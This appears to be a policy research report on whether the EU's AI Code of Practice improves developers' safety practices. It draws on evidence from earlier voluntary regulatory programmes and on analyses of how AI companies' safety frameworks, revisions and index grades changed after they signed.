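Governance researchers could detect the effect of the Cadbury code because they had hundreds of companies to compare. METR found only twelve AI developers with published safety policies. If forced departures of chief executives at twelve companies rose as they did among the Cadbury adopters, from 2.7% to 5% a year, the expected number over four years would rise from 1.3 to 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Developers release models more often than they dismiss chief executives, so researchers may find better outcomes to count, but they will probably have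 to study each developer closely instead of relying on averages.

Researchers studying the Code will also have less public evidence. The governance studies used annual reports, newspapers and share prices, which anyone can obtain, but signatories to the Code send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. An outside researcher therefore could not score these documents as Bianchi and colleagues scored the Italian procedures.

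The biggest difference between corporate governance failures and AI safety failures is who gets hurt. When a board protects a failing chief executive, the shareholders lose money, so they have a reason to read the company's explanation, and they can vote or sell in response. If a developer skimps on testing and its model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on people who own no shares and never agreed to take the risk. The developer's shareholders may even have gained from the earlier release. Rising company value, which Fauver and colleagues treat as a sign of success, would be a poor sign that a safety code was working, because a code that made developers delay dangerous models might well lower it.

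Whether a code changes conduct also depends on the kind of measure. Fauver and colleagues point out in their draft that outsiders can verify compliance with board reforms fairly easily. A few of the Code's provisions are also easy to verify, such as the requirement to separate the executive who monitors risk from those who create it. The British evidence gives some reason to expect that these will change conduct. But most of the safety work, including the quality of tests and the strength of safeguards, is closer to the Italian procedures.

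In some respects the Code's position is stronger, because binding duties and large fines back it. The AI Office also supervises so few developers that it could read every report in full each year, which the FRC cannot do for the companies it oversees. But many people can read a listed company's explanation, so an analyst or a journalist may notice a bad one that the regulator missed. Hardly anyone outside the AI Office will have a copy of a model report, so others are unlikely to catch a weakness it overlooks.

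## How have other programmes that trade legal relief for commitments performed?

A developer that signs the AI Code answers to a regulator, which offers easier treatment in return for commitments, whereas a British company that departs from the governance code answers to its shareholders. Governments have made similar bargains over factory emissions, workplace injuries, personal data and false information online. Some of the companies that took part improved, but under one programme more than 200 companies falsely claimed to be members, and regulators acted against only a few.

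### A chemical industry code without legal relief

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, is a useful comparison because it offered its members no formal legal relief. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices and graded their own progress each year in a report that the chief executive signed. The code set no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste but decided by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper.

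King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their toxic emissions to a public register, so the researchers could weight each chemical by how poisonous it is and compare every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. From the start, members were larger, better known, more dependent on chemicals and dirtier than other companies.

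In a simple comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half across the industry. Non-members improved faster after the code began, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to non-members.

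Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company increasingly harmed the others before the industry formed Responsible Care, and that this harm shrank afterwards. Members may therefore have gained a better reputation without having cleaner plants.

Companies that join a code may also differ from others in ways that no register records. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted for this by predicting membership from factors that should not affect a plant's own pollution, such as conditions at the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between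 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

The size of that effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft covering fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis.

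The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They predicted membership from the pressure regulators put on companies over pollution, because that pressure should affect the decision to join but not the number of accidents. Membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of roughly 69%.

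The most likely explanation is that accidents and pollution harm different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while legal emissions mostly harm neighbours. A company that already wants fewer explosions can use a code's good advice. AI developers have similar reasons to stop thieves from copying a model's parameters, so voluntary commitments on security may work better than commitments on harms that fall mainly on people outside the company.

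The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with non-members before and after this change, using data from 1996 to 2010 on 1,136 facilities belonging to 566 companies. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Perhaps members had already made the easy improvements, or certifiers mostly examined management systems that were in good order on paper.

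### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Under its current Audit Policy, a company has 21 days from discovery to disclose a violation and normally 60 days to correct it. If the company found the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

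Suppose a company saved $200,000 by not replacing a filter, and the seriousness of the violation would add $500,000 to the fine. If an inspector finds the old filter, the company pays $700,000. If the company reports it first and meets the conditions, it pays $200,000. It still loses what it saved, and it gets the discount only for a particular violation that it has admitted and repaired, not for merely announcing an auditing programme.

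The EPA presented the number of disclosures as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations that companies disclosed with the ones that EPA inspectors found. The typical disclosed violation was fairly minor. Companies were more likely to admit to missing or faulty reports than to illegal emissions.

This could mean that companies disclose only violations that have minor consequences for them. It could also mean that inspectors look for emissions and rarely check forms, leaving more paperwork violations for companies to find. Either way, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of pollution, and one would have to look at how companies behaved after they disclosed.

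Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied self-policing at American industrial facilities in several papers. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), the final version of their main study, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile moved inspectors and other resources away from these facilities, and Toffel and Short concluded that the improvements justified the lighter treatment.

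The average combines very different results for different facilities. In the 2008 version, Toffel and Short reported that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among facilities with a history of violations.

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. It covers facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.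 Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is a useful supplement to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

Regular inspections and explicit threats can affect companies differently. An inspector who visits every plant in the area each year will probably notice if a company stops its audits. A company that has just received a letter threatening prosecution may promise an audit programme to avoid it, then lose interest once the threat has passed. For the AI Code, this suggests that a developer that signed freely and then faces regular questions is more likely to keep its commitments than one that signed to escape an investigation.

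All of these facilities chose to disclose, so some may have been about to improve anyway. Companies can also use disclosure to reduce inspections. Among plants that handle hazardous waste, those inspected often were more likely to disclose a violation, and disclosure made later inspections less likely. Plants with poor records gained more from this than plants with good ones. A plant could therefore disclose a minor violation, such as a late form, while hiding a serious one, such as a leaking tank.

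### Fewer inspections for exemplary workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) offers more valuable relief. Since 1982 it has exempted workplaces in its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) from routine inspections, though it still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

In return, OSHA requires a site to analyse its hazards, control them, train its staff and involve them in the work, and to have done all this for at least a year before it applies. Its injury rate must be below the average for its industry. Three to five people then visit for about four days, and some of them may be volunteers from other member sites. OSHA revisits sites in the top tier, called Star, only every three to five years.

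The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Membership had grown from 1,039 sites to 2,174 in five years. OSHA's head office set its regions an annual target for new sites, and regional managers told GAO they would struggle to expand further with their existing staff.

Between January 2003 and August 2008, there were 32 deaths at 30 member sites. GAO found no record in the programme's files of what its managers had done in response. From interviews with officials and separate inspection records, it found that OSHA had let 17 of the 30 sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. Five others went on probation for a year, five withdrew, and three were still under investigation. One of the 17 sites had three deaths on separate occasions. Another site kept its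 Star status after inspectors found ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious.

Member sites were probably safer than average, despite the deaths. The programme covered about 885,000 workers by 2008, and a rough calculation gives around one death a year per 100,000 workers, against four or five nationally. The real gap may be smaller, because the national figure includes road crashes and farm accidents. The list of deaths may also have been incomplete, since GAO found a site missing from it.

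Officials told GAO that the best evidence for OSHA's programme was that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages. But OSHA admitted only sites with low injury rates, so one would expect members' rates to be below average whether or not joining made them safer. To find out whether it did, OSHA would have had to compare members with similar sites outside the programme, and it had not done so. It had paid for a survey of members, but only 34% completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

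The injury figures were also unreliable. In a random sample of 184 sites, GAO found that the rates sites reported differed from those OSHA noted on its visits in 35% of the cases where it could compare the two. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, the regions had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records, so they could not check the rates properly. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to press workers not to report injuries. Companies have a reason to make their injury rates look good when those rates earn them relief from inspection.

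12% of sites had at least one three-year injury rate above the industry average, which should have led to a plan for reducing it. One Star site had also been above average for four earlier years.

Five years earlier, GAO had viewed OSHA's voluntary programmes more favourably. Its 2004 report described many positive outcomes, based on what employers and employees said at nine worksites, according to the trade press article *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* (EHS Today). People at the worksites in the later review also praised the programme for a more cooperative relationship with OSHA and for getting old safety problems fixed. These accounts may well be true, but the auditors found the lapses only by reviewing the files. The U.S. Department of Labor promised to address the problems, and *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, August 2009) ordered the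 regional offices to change how they ran the programme.

### Permission to move personal data

European law in the 1990s restricted the transfer of personal data to countries that protected privacy poorly, and the United States had no general privacy law. The Safe Harbor, which the European Commission accepted in 2000, let American companies receive the data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles. Each company published its promise and certified itself every year to the US Department of Commerce, which kept the list of members. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could take a company to court for breaking its promise.

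This relief was very valuable because a company without it needed another legal basis for every transfer. A company could get it immediately by filling in a form.

In *The US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2008) checked the whole list for Galexia, an Australian consultancy. He downloaded 1,597 entries on 17 October 2008 and removed duplicates, companies whose certification had lapsed and a few that held no European data, which left 1,109 current members. Only 348 of them had the basic things a customer with a complaint would need, such as a privacy policy that mentioned the Safe Harbor and named an independent body to settle disputes.

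The largest group to fail, 279 companies, did not say who would settle disputes. Another 107 had chosen arbitrators that Connolly considered unaffordable. The American Arbitration Association charged $120 to $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum. He also failed 151 companies that released their privacy policy only on request or to people with a password, which is harsh on any that handled only their own employees' data. But he tested only one of the seven principles, and some of the 348 companies that passed had privacy policies two sentences long, so a full check would probably have failed many more.

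He also found 206 companies that falsely claimed to be members, some of them for five years. Private privacy-seal schemes had vouched for 36 of these companies as Safe Harbor members.

Regulators had early evidence of problems with Safe Harbor. The European Commission reviewed the scheme in 2002 and 2004, and its second review found that fewer than half the organisations had posted privacy policies reflecting all seven principles. In October 2009 the FTC announced settlements with six companies over false claims of membership. Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* (2009) reports that the settlements forbade the companies from misrepresenting their membership of any privacy or security programme. This was already illegal, and the companies paid no penalty.

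Connolly repeated the exercise and gave the results to the European Parliament. *EU/US Safe Harbor* (2013) counted 427 false claims, up from 331 in 2010. But the scheme had also grown, and about one in seven public claims was false in 2013, close to the share in 2008. Six settlements with small companies had made no visible difference.

Members' documents had improved. More than 90% now had a public privacy policy, and more than 80% included basic information about the Safe Harbor. But over 30% still did not give details of who would settle a dispute, and 614 members had chosen one of the two expensive arbitrators. Companies had made the changes that only required adding a paragraph to a website, but they had made much less progress on giving customers a usable way to complain, which could cost the company money each time someone used it.

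The EU-US Safe Harbour scheme ended in October 2015, when the Court of Justice invalidated the Commission decision behind it in a case about American surveillance. All members lost their legal protection that day, however well they had complied.

### Certifiers for children's websites

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires American websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the FTC to approve them. The law then treats a company that follows approved guidelines as complying with the FTC's rule. That is stronger protection than any code under the AI Act gives. In return, the groups that run these programmes are supposed to review every member at least once a year and discipline those that fall short.

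Members pay the group that reviews them, so a strict reviewer risks losing customers to a lenient one. TRUSTe, which ran one of the approved programmes and also issued seals to Safe Harbor members, told the public it recertified its clients every year. In November 2014 the FTC charged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these recertifications between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. In 2021 another certifier, Aristotle, gave up its approval after FTC staff raised concerns that it was not monitoring its members properly.

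These cases show that a regulator can delegate its checks and still have to supervise the organisations that carry them out. The FTC seems to have drawn this conclusion. Its 2025 amendments to the rule require each programme to report more to the agency about how it disciplines its members, and to publish a list of them so that parents and journalists can at least see which companies claim the protection.

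### A pledge that became part of the law

The EU's code on disinformation is the programme most similar to the AI Code, since the Commission sponsored both. Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies signed the first version in October 2018. Their commitments included making political advertising more transparent and acting against fake accounts, and they reported on their own progress. They got no legal relief, but the Commission said it would consider legislation if the results were disappointing.

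In September 2020 the European Commission found that platforms had applied the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation unevenly, defined its terms differently and supplied too little data for anyone to judge its effect. In June 2022 the platforms signed a longer version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, but each could choose which commitments to accept. Twitter, now X, left in May 2023.

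The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, then gave the disinformation code legal weight. The act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and following a recognised code can help show that they have. The Commission and the national regulators recognised the code in February 2025, with effect from 1 July. From that date, the independent auditors that each of these platforms must hire every year also check whether it has kept its commitments under the code.

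Some platforms cut back their commitments before the audits began. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and would leave the code's commitments on fact-checking. The prospect of an auditor finding a company in breach probably removed some empty promises from the code, along with some that might have been useful. It is too early to say whether the remaining commitments have changed what platforms do. The auditors, like the children's privacy certifiers, also work for the companies they examine.

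### Which features go with improvement

| Programme | Relief | Who checked | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None | Members themselves; outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | Pollution no better or worse than at similar plants; fewer accidents |
| EPA Audit Policy | Lower fine for a violation the company reports and repairs | The EPA, which kept inspecting | Full fine if an inspector finds it first | Better compliance, mainly at facilities with clean records |
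| Voluntary Protection Programs | No routine inspections | OSHA staff and volunteers from member sites, every 3–5 years for Star sites | Removal, seldom used even after deaths | Low injury rates on entry; effect of joining unknown |
| US–EU Safe Harbor | Permission to receive European data | Nobody routinely | FTC action, rare and without fines | 348 of 1,109 members met basic requirements in 2008 |
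| Children's privacy programmes | The law treats members that follow the guidelines as compliant | Private certifiers that members pay | Discipline by the certifier; FTC action | One certifier skipped over 1,000 annual reviews |
| EU disinformation code | None until 2025; now helps to show compliance | Platforms' own reports; hired auditors since July 2025 | Fines only for breaking the law behind it | Uneven application by 2020; fewer promises before audits began |

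The Audit Policy has the best evidence of improvement. Unlike the others, it requires a company to admit a particular violation and repair it to get relief. Under the Safe Harbor, a company got the full benefit on the day it certified itself and kept it even if it then did nothing. OSHA checked sites before granting relief but seldom withdrew it. GAO's 17 sites illustrate how hard a regulator can find it to expel a member it has publicly called exemplary.

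Continued inspection probably matters even more. The EPA lowered fines but kept inspecting plants, and the most closely monitored facilities were the ones that kept their commitments. OSHA stopped its routine inspections, so it lost the information it needed to notice when a site was getting worse. Reducing fines therefore seems safer than reducing inspections.

Outside certification has a weaker record than one might expect. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which sets out Andrew King's views, lists impartial evaluation as a mark of effective programmes and says the more successful ones often use third parties. Yet certification did not measurably reduce chemical accidents, and TRUSTe often didn't carry out its reviews. Certification's effectiveness may depend on who picks and pays the certifier and what happens to the findings.

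King and Lenox describe a more hopeful case, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to inspect its own plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It twice took its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI developers are as few as nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely and have no comparable body of their own that would report one of them to the regulator.

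A company's past conduct is also a good predictor of how it will use legal relief. Facilities with clean records kept their promises to the EPA but those with bad records mostly did not, so a programme can look successful while changing little at the companies that cause most of the harm. Nobody has run an experiment in any of these fields, and each comparison relies on companies that volunteered and may already have been improving. That bias usually makes a programme look better than it is, so the poor results of Responsible Care on pollution are more believable and the good results of the Audit Policy a little less so.

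Of the AI Code's two main benefits, the possible reduction in a fine is similar to what the EPA offers, if the Commission grants it only for work actually done. The prospect of fewer requests for information is closer to what OSHA offers, and it carries the same danger.

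## Have AI developers' practices improved since they signed?

Developers that signed the Code have published longer safety documents since July 2025, but there is little public evidence that they test or protect their models better because they signed. The best-rated signatories were ahead of their rivals before the Code existed. Meta, which declined to sign, has since improved about as much as any signatory. American state laws also gave all these companies a separate reason to write more down.

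### Promises that carried no legal benefit

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have outsiders search their models for dangerous behaviour and to protect unreleased model parameters from theft. The White House offered no legal relief in return, set up no way to check on the companies and could not punish any that did nothing.

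Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who find flaws in its AI systems. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 and gave one point for every indicator the evidence satisfied. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

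Companies scored lowest on protecting model parameters, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The indicators were cybersecurity for the parameters, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so their results don't prove that the 11 companies left their models unguarded. A company with good security that disclosed nothing about it would have scored the same as one with no security. The companies had not promised to publish evidence about their security, and a company might reasonably keep its defences secret. Some of them also developed few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

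The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. Five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) later signed the whole EU Code; Meta did not. These five were already among the most thorough at documenting their work when it brought no legal benefit, so a comparison between signatories and everyone else would favour the signatories even if the Code had no effect.

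Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they had done anything they would not have done anyway. The Code requires signatories to submit many reports to the AI Office, but it doesn't require them to explain what they changed because they signed.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, although the Commission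 had promised legal certainty.

Signing early is little evidence of a company's safety work, since promising to sign takes almost no immediate effort. The most careful companies might be expected to sign first because they had the least to change, but the order of signing doesn't fit this well. OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025 that it would sign, making it the second leading developer to do so, after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A year later, Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

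### The gap before signing

The most detailed ratings of developers' safety frameworks come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a since-revised study from the non-profit SaferAI. It rated the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for moderate treatment, and 100% only for exemplary treatment. Saying that the company "will" do something earned more than saying that it "may".

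The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Six of the twelve companies signed the whole Code, and their average score was 22%. The five that signed none of it (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA) averaged 16%. The difference comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, as the other four signatories (Amazon, Cohere, Google and Microsoft) also averaged 16%. Meta scored 21%, one point more than Google.

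Anthropic's framework dated from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025, so signing the Code cannot explain their lead. The Code's drafts, which developers had been discussing since late 2024, might have influenced them a little. But both companies had published their first frameworks in 2023, before drafting began, and had also been among the highest scorers on the White House commitments.

The ratings also provide a baseline for particular measures in the Code. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in any detail. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The Code covers both, so if it were changing what companies do, these scores should rise sooner at signatories than at other companies.

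Stelling and colleagues rated the text of the frameworks, not what companies did. For instance, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company whose models are not very capable can also easily promise a lot, because it will rarely have to act on the promise. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers.

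### How the frameworks changed afterwards

A framework is useful to outsiders only if the company can't quietly rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the same twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. It counted changes such as those to a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or the strength of the obligation (for example, replacing "will" with "may"), but not improvements in wording.

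Google's September 2025 revision made one threshold less specific, although Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The threshold had been a model that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure to indicate when stronger safeguards would apply.

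Companies changed 306 existing commitments, and 75% of these were weakened, removed or moved to another document. They also added 173 new ones. Together with the commitments they strengthened, that makes about 249 improvements against 230 commitments weakened, removed or moved, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. But this count gives every commitment equal weight, and a new promise to review a document each year doesn't make up for dropping a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

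The companies' own announcements and changelogs did not mention 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned only a general class of commitment, as when a company writes that its safeguards have become less prescriptive. Companies were less open about weakenings, 70% of which went unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Zhu used AI models to do much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications differed fairly often on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% total for unannounced and partly announced changes could be several points too high or too low. They were much more consistent on whether a commitment had become weaker.

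Zhu's counts for each revision allow a rough comparison of signatories with other companies since the Code appeared. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which signed, weakened 88 commitments and strengthened 25. Meta and Naver, which did not sign, weakened 22 and strengthened 17. Most of the gap comes from the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, which weakened 56 commitments. Google and Microsoft together weakened 32 and strengthened 21, which is close to Meta and Naver's record.

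Anthropic's revision removed its promise to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. The company explained this decision at length, which Stelling and colleagues thought better than changing a framework without comment. But Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of the revision's 86 changes, even in general terms. One of these changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

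Google's safety framework became vaguer, then firmer. The September 2025 version replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models. Under the Code, which Google had signed weeks earlier, developers should clearly assign responsibility for risk. The next version, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. In a post since updated, Google DeepMind (2025) describes the main addition as new capability levels for spotting less extreme risks earlier.

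xAI's record is the worst among the signatories. A draft of its framework from February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which it released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework appeared in August, within weeks of xAI's agreement to sign the safety chapter, and no longer contained them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. xAI revised the framework again in December 2025 and June 2026 and never published an account of what it had changed. The Code requires a changelog, but the company only has to give it to the AI Office.

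### Two sets of documents

These counts have a major limitation as evidence about the Code. Zhu traced the companies' voluntary policies, but Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for legal purposes as well. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, also serves as the public summary of the framework it prepared under the Code. It sets out how OpenAI meets "baseline legal requirements", while the older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go further.

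A signatory can therefore weaken its voluntary policy without changing what it has told the AI Office. For a company that previously made promises only on its website, with only its reputation at stake, the legal document is probably an improvement because a regulator can ask about it. But the arrangement also makes the voluntary policy easier to abandon, because a company that knows which document the regulator reads has less reason to keep the more ambitious one.

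Some evidence suggests that having a compliance framework led Anthropic to weaken its voluntary policy, but it doesn't prove this. Anthropic weakened the policy two months after publishing the framework. It also moved its commitments on security audits from the policy to the framework, but did not link the two documents when it explained the changes. Its stated reason for giving up the pause concerned acting alone, and it might have made the same decision without any legal document. Outsiders also can't trace changes to the framework directly, because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three of the four versions it had produced by July 2026. They have to rely on the company's changelog.

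Zhu suggests requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The Code requires a changelog, but a company can write it in general terms. The AI Office receives every new version of a signatory's commitments, so it could already make Zhu's list itself.

### Grades a year after signing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has graded developers since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades and did not set fixed weights for the indicators.

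Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google a C, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F. The table compares these grades with those in the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The experts finished scoring the July edition just before the first companies signed the Code.

| Developer | Chapters signed | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Index grade: July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 | Commitments weakened / strengthened / added since the Code (Zhu) |
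|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | 34% | C+, C+, C+ | 56 / 4 / 26 |
| OpenAI | All | 33% | C, C+, C | No revision to trace |
| Google | All | 20% | C-, C, C | 23 / 17 / 19 |
| xAI | Safety and security | 16% | D, D, F | 42 / 23 / 22 |
| Meta | None | 21% | D, D, D+ | 11 / 13 / 57 |

Anthropic's figures in the last column leave out its smaller revisions, which it published with every edit marked.

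The three full signatories ranked in the same order on the index before and after signing, and all three were already ahead of xAI and Meta. Over the year, Google rose by one step, while Anthropic and OpenAI ended where they began. Meta, which is not a full signatory, also rose by one step. The index didn't detect any safety improvement from signing the Code in its first year.

The index is only a rough measure of whether practices have improved. One of its indicators is whether a company signed the Code, so signatories get some credit just for signing. Its grades for safety frameworks rest on SaferAI's indicators, so they aren't independent of the ratings by Stelling and colleagues. The latest edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which made it harder for some companies to score well. The experts may also expect more each year as models become more capable, so a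 steady grade could hide some improvement.

xAI's fall from D to F had several causes that have little to do with the safety chapter. The experts criticised it for reports that people had used its Grok models to create sexual images of children, and it failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. But it also received a D for its safety framework and a D- for assessing risk. One reviewer found that nothing connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The safety chapter requires exactly this connection, so either xAI had not carried out a central part of what it signed or it had explained its procedure only to the AI Office.

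Mistral promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and signed the Code the following year, but it had still not published one when the institute collected its evidence. It may have sent a framework to the AI Office privately, or it may have no model in the systemic-risk class. Still, its case shows that a company can be a full signatory without giving the public any more evidence than it did before signing.

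The experts' most worrying finding is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not, have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approach dangerous limits, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The Code has not replaced these promises, because signatories decide for themselves when a model's risks are unacceptable.

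### What the signatories say

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the AI Office received its enforcement powers. OpenAI writes that it has strengthened its approach in line with the EU's rules, but nearly all its examples are older than the Code. It cites the extensive model testing it has done "for years", its reports on new models, its network of outside testers and its 2023 Preparedness Framework. The clearest new item is the Frontier Governance Framework, a document that explains how OpenAI's practices align with the law.

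Companies' accounts of their own conduct are weak evidence, but OpenAI's is interesting because the company had a reason to give the Code more credit, having helped to draft it and writing for European readers. It also had a reason to give less, since saying that the Code made it much safer would mean admitting that it was less safe before. Anthropic gave a similar account when it announced that it would sign, describing the Code's safety frameworks as building on its own scaling policy. Both accounts suggest that the two companies mostly wrote down for the regulator what they were already doing.

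OpenAI seems to have filled one gap. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies in spring 2026, OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Its new framework describes how staff should detect and investigate an incident, decide whether the law requires a report, and send one before the deadline. Staff may not follow the written procedure, but a company with a legal deadline of a few days is much more likely to meet it if staff know in advance who has to decide.

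### American laws and the AI Act itself

The incident procedure can't be credited to the Code alone, because state laws in California and New York also require one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to publish any materially changed version within 30 days with their reasons, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

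California's SB 53 may give companies a stronger reason than the Code to keep their commitments. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The Code has no such penalty. But the risk of fines may also lead companies to promise less, so SB 53 could explain weakened commitments as easily as new documents.

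The companies attribute much of the change to California. Anthropic presented its compliance framework in December 2025 as an answer to SB 53, and OpenAI (2026) named both SB 53 and the Code when it announced its governance framework. Neither seems to have made companies more open about revisions. Companies clearly announced 40% of their changes before 1 January 2026 and 33% afterwards, although these figures cover only three revisions before that date and five after it.

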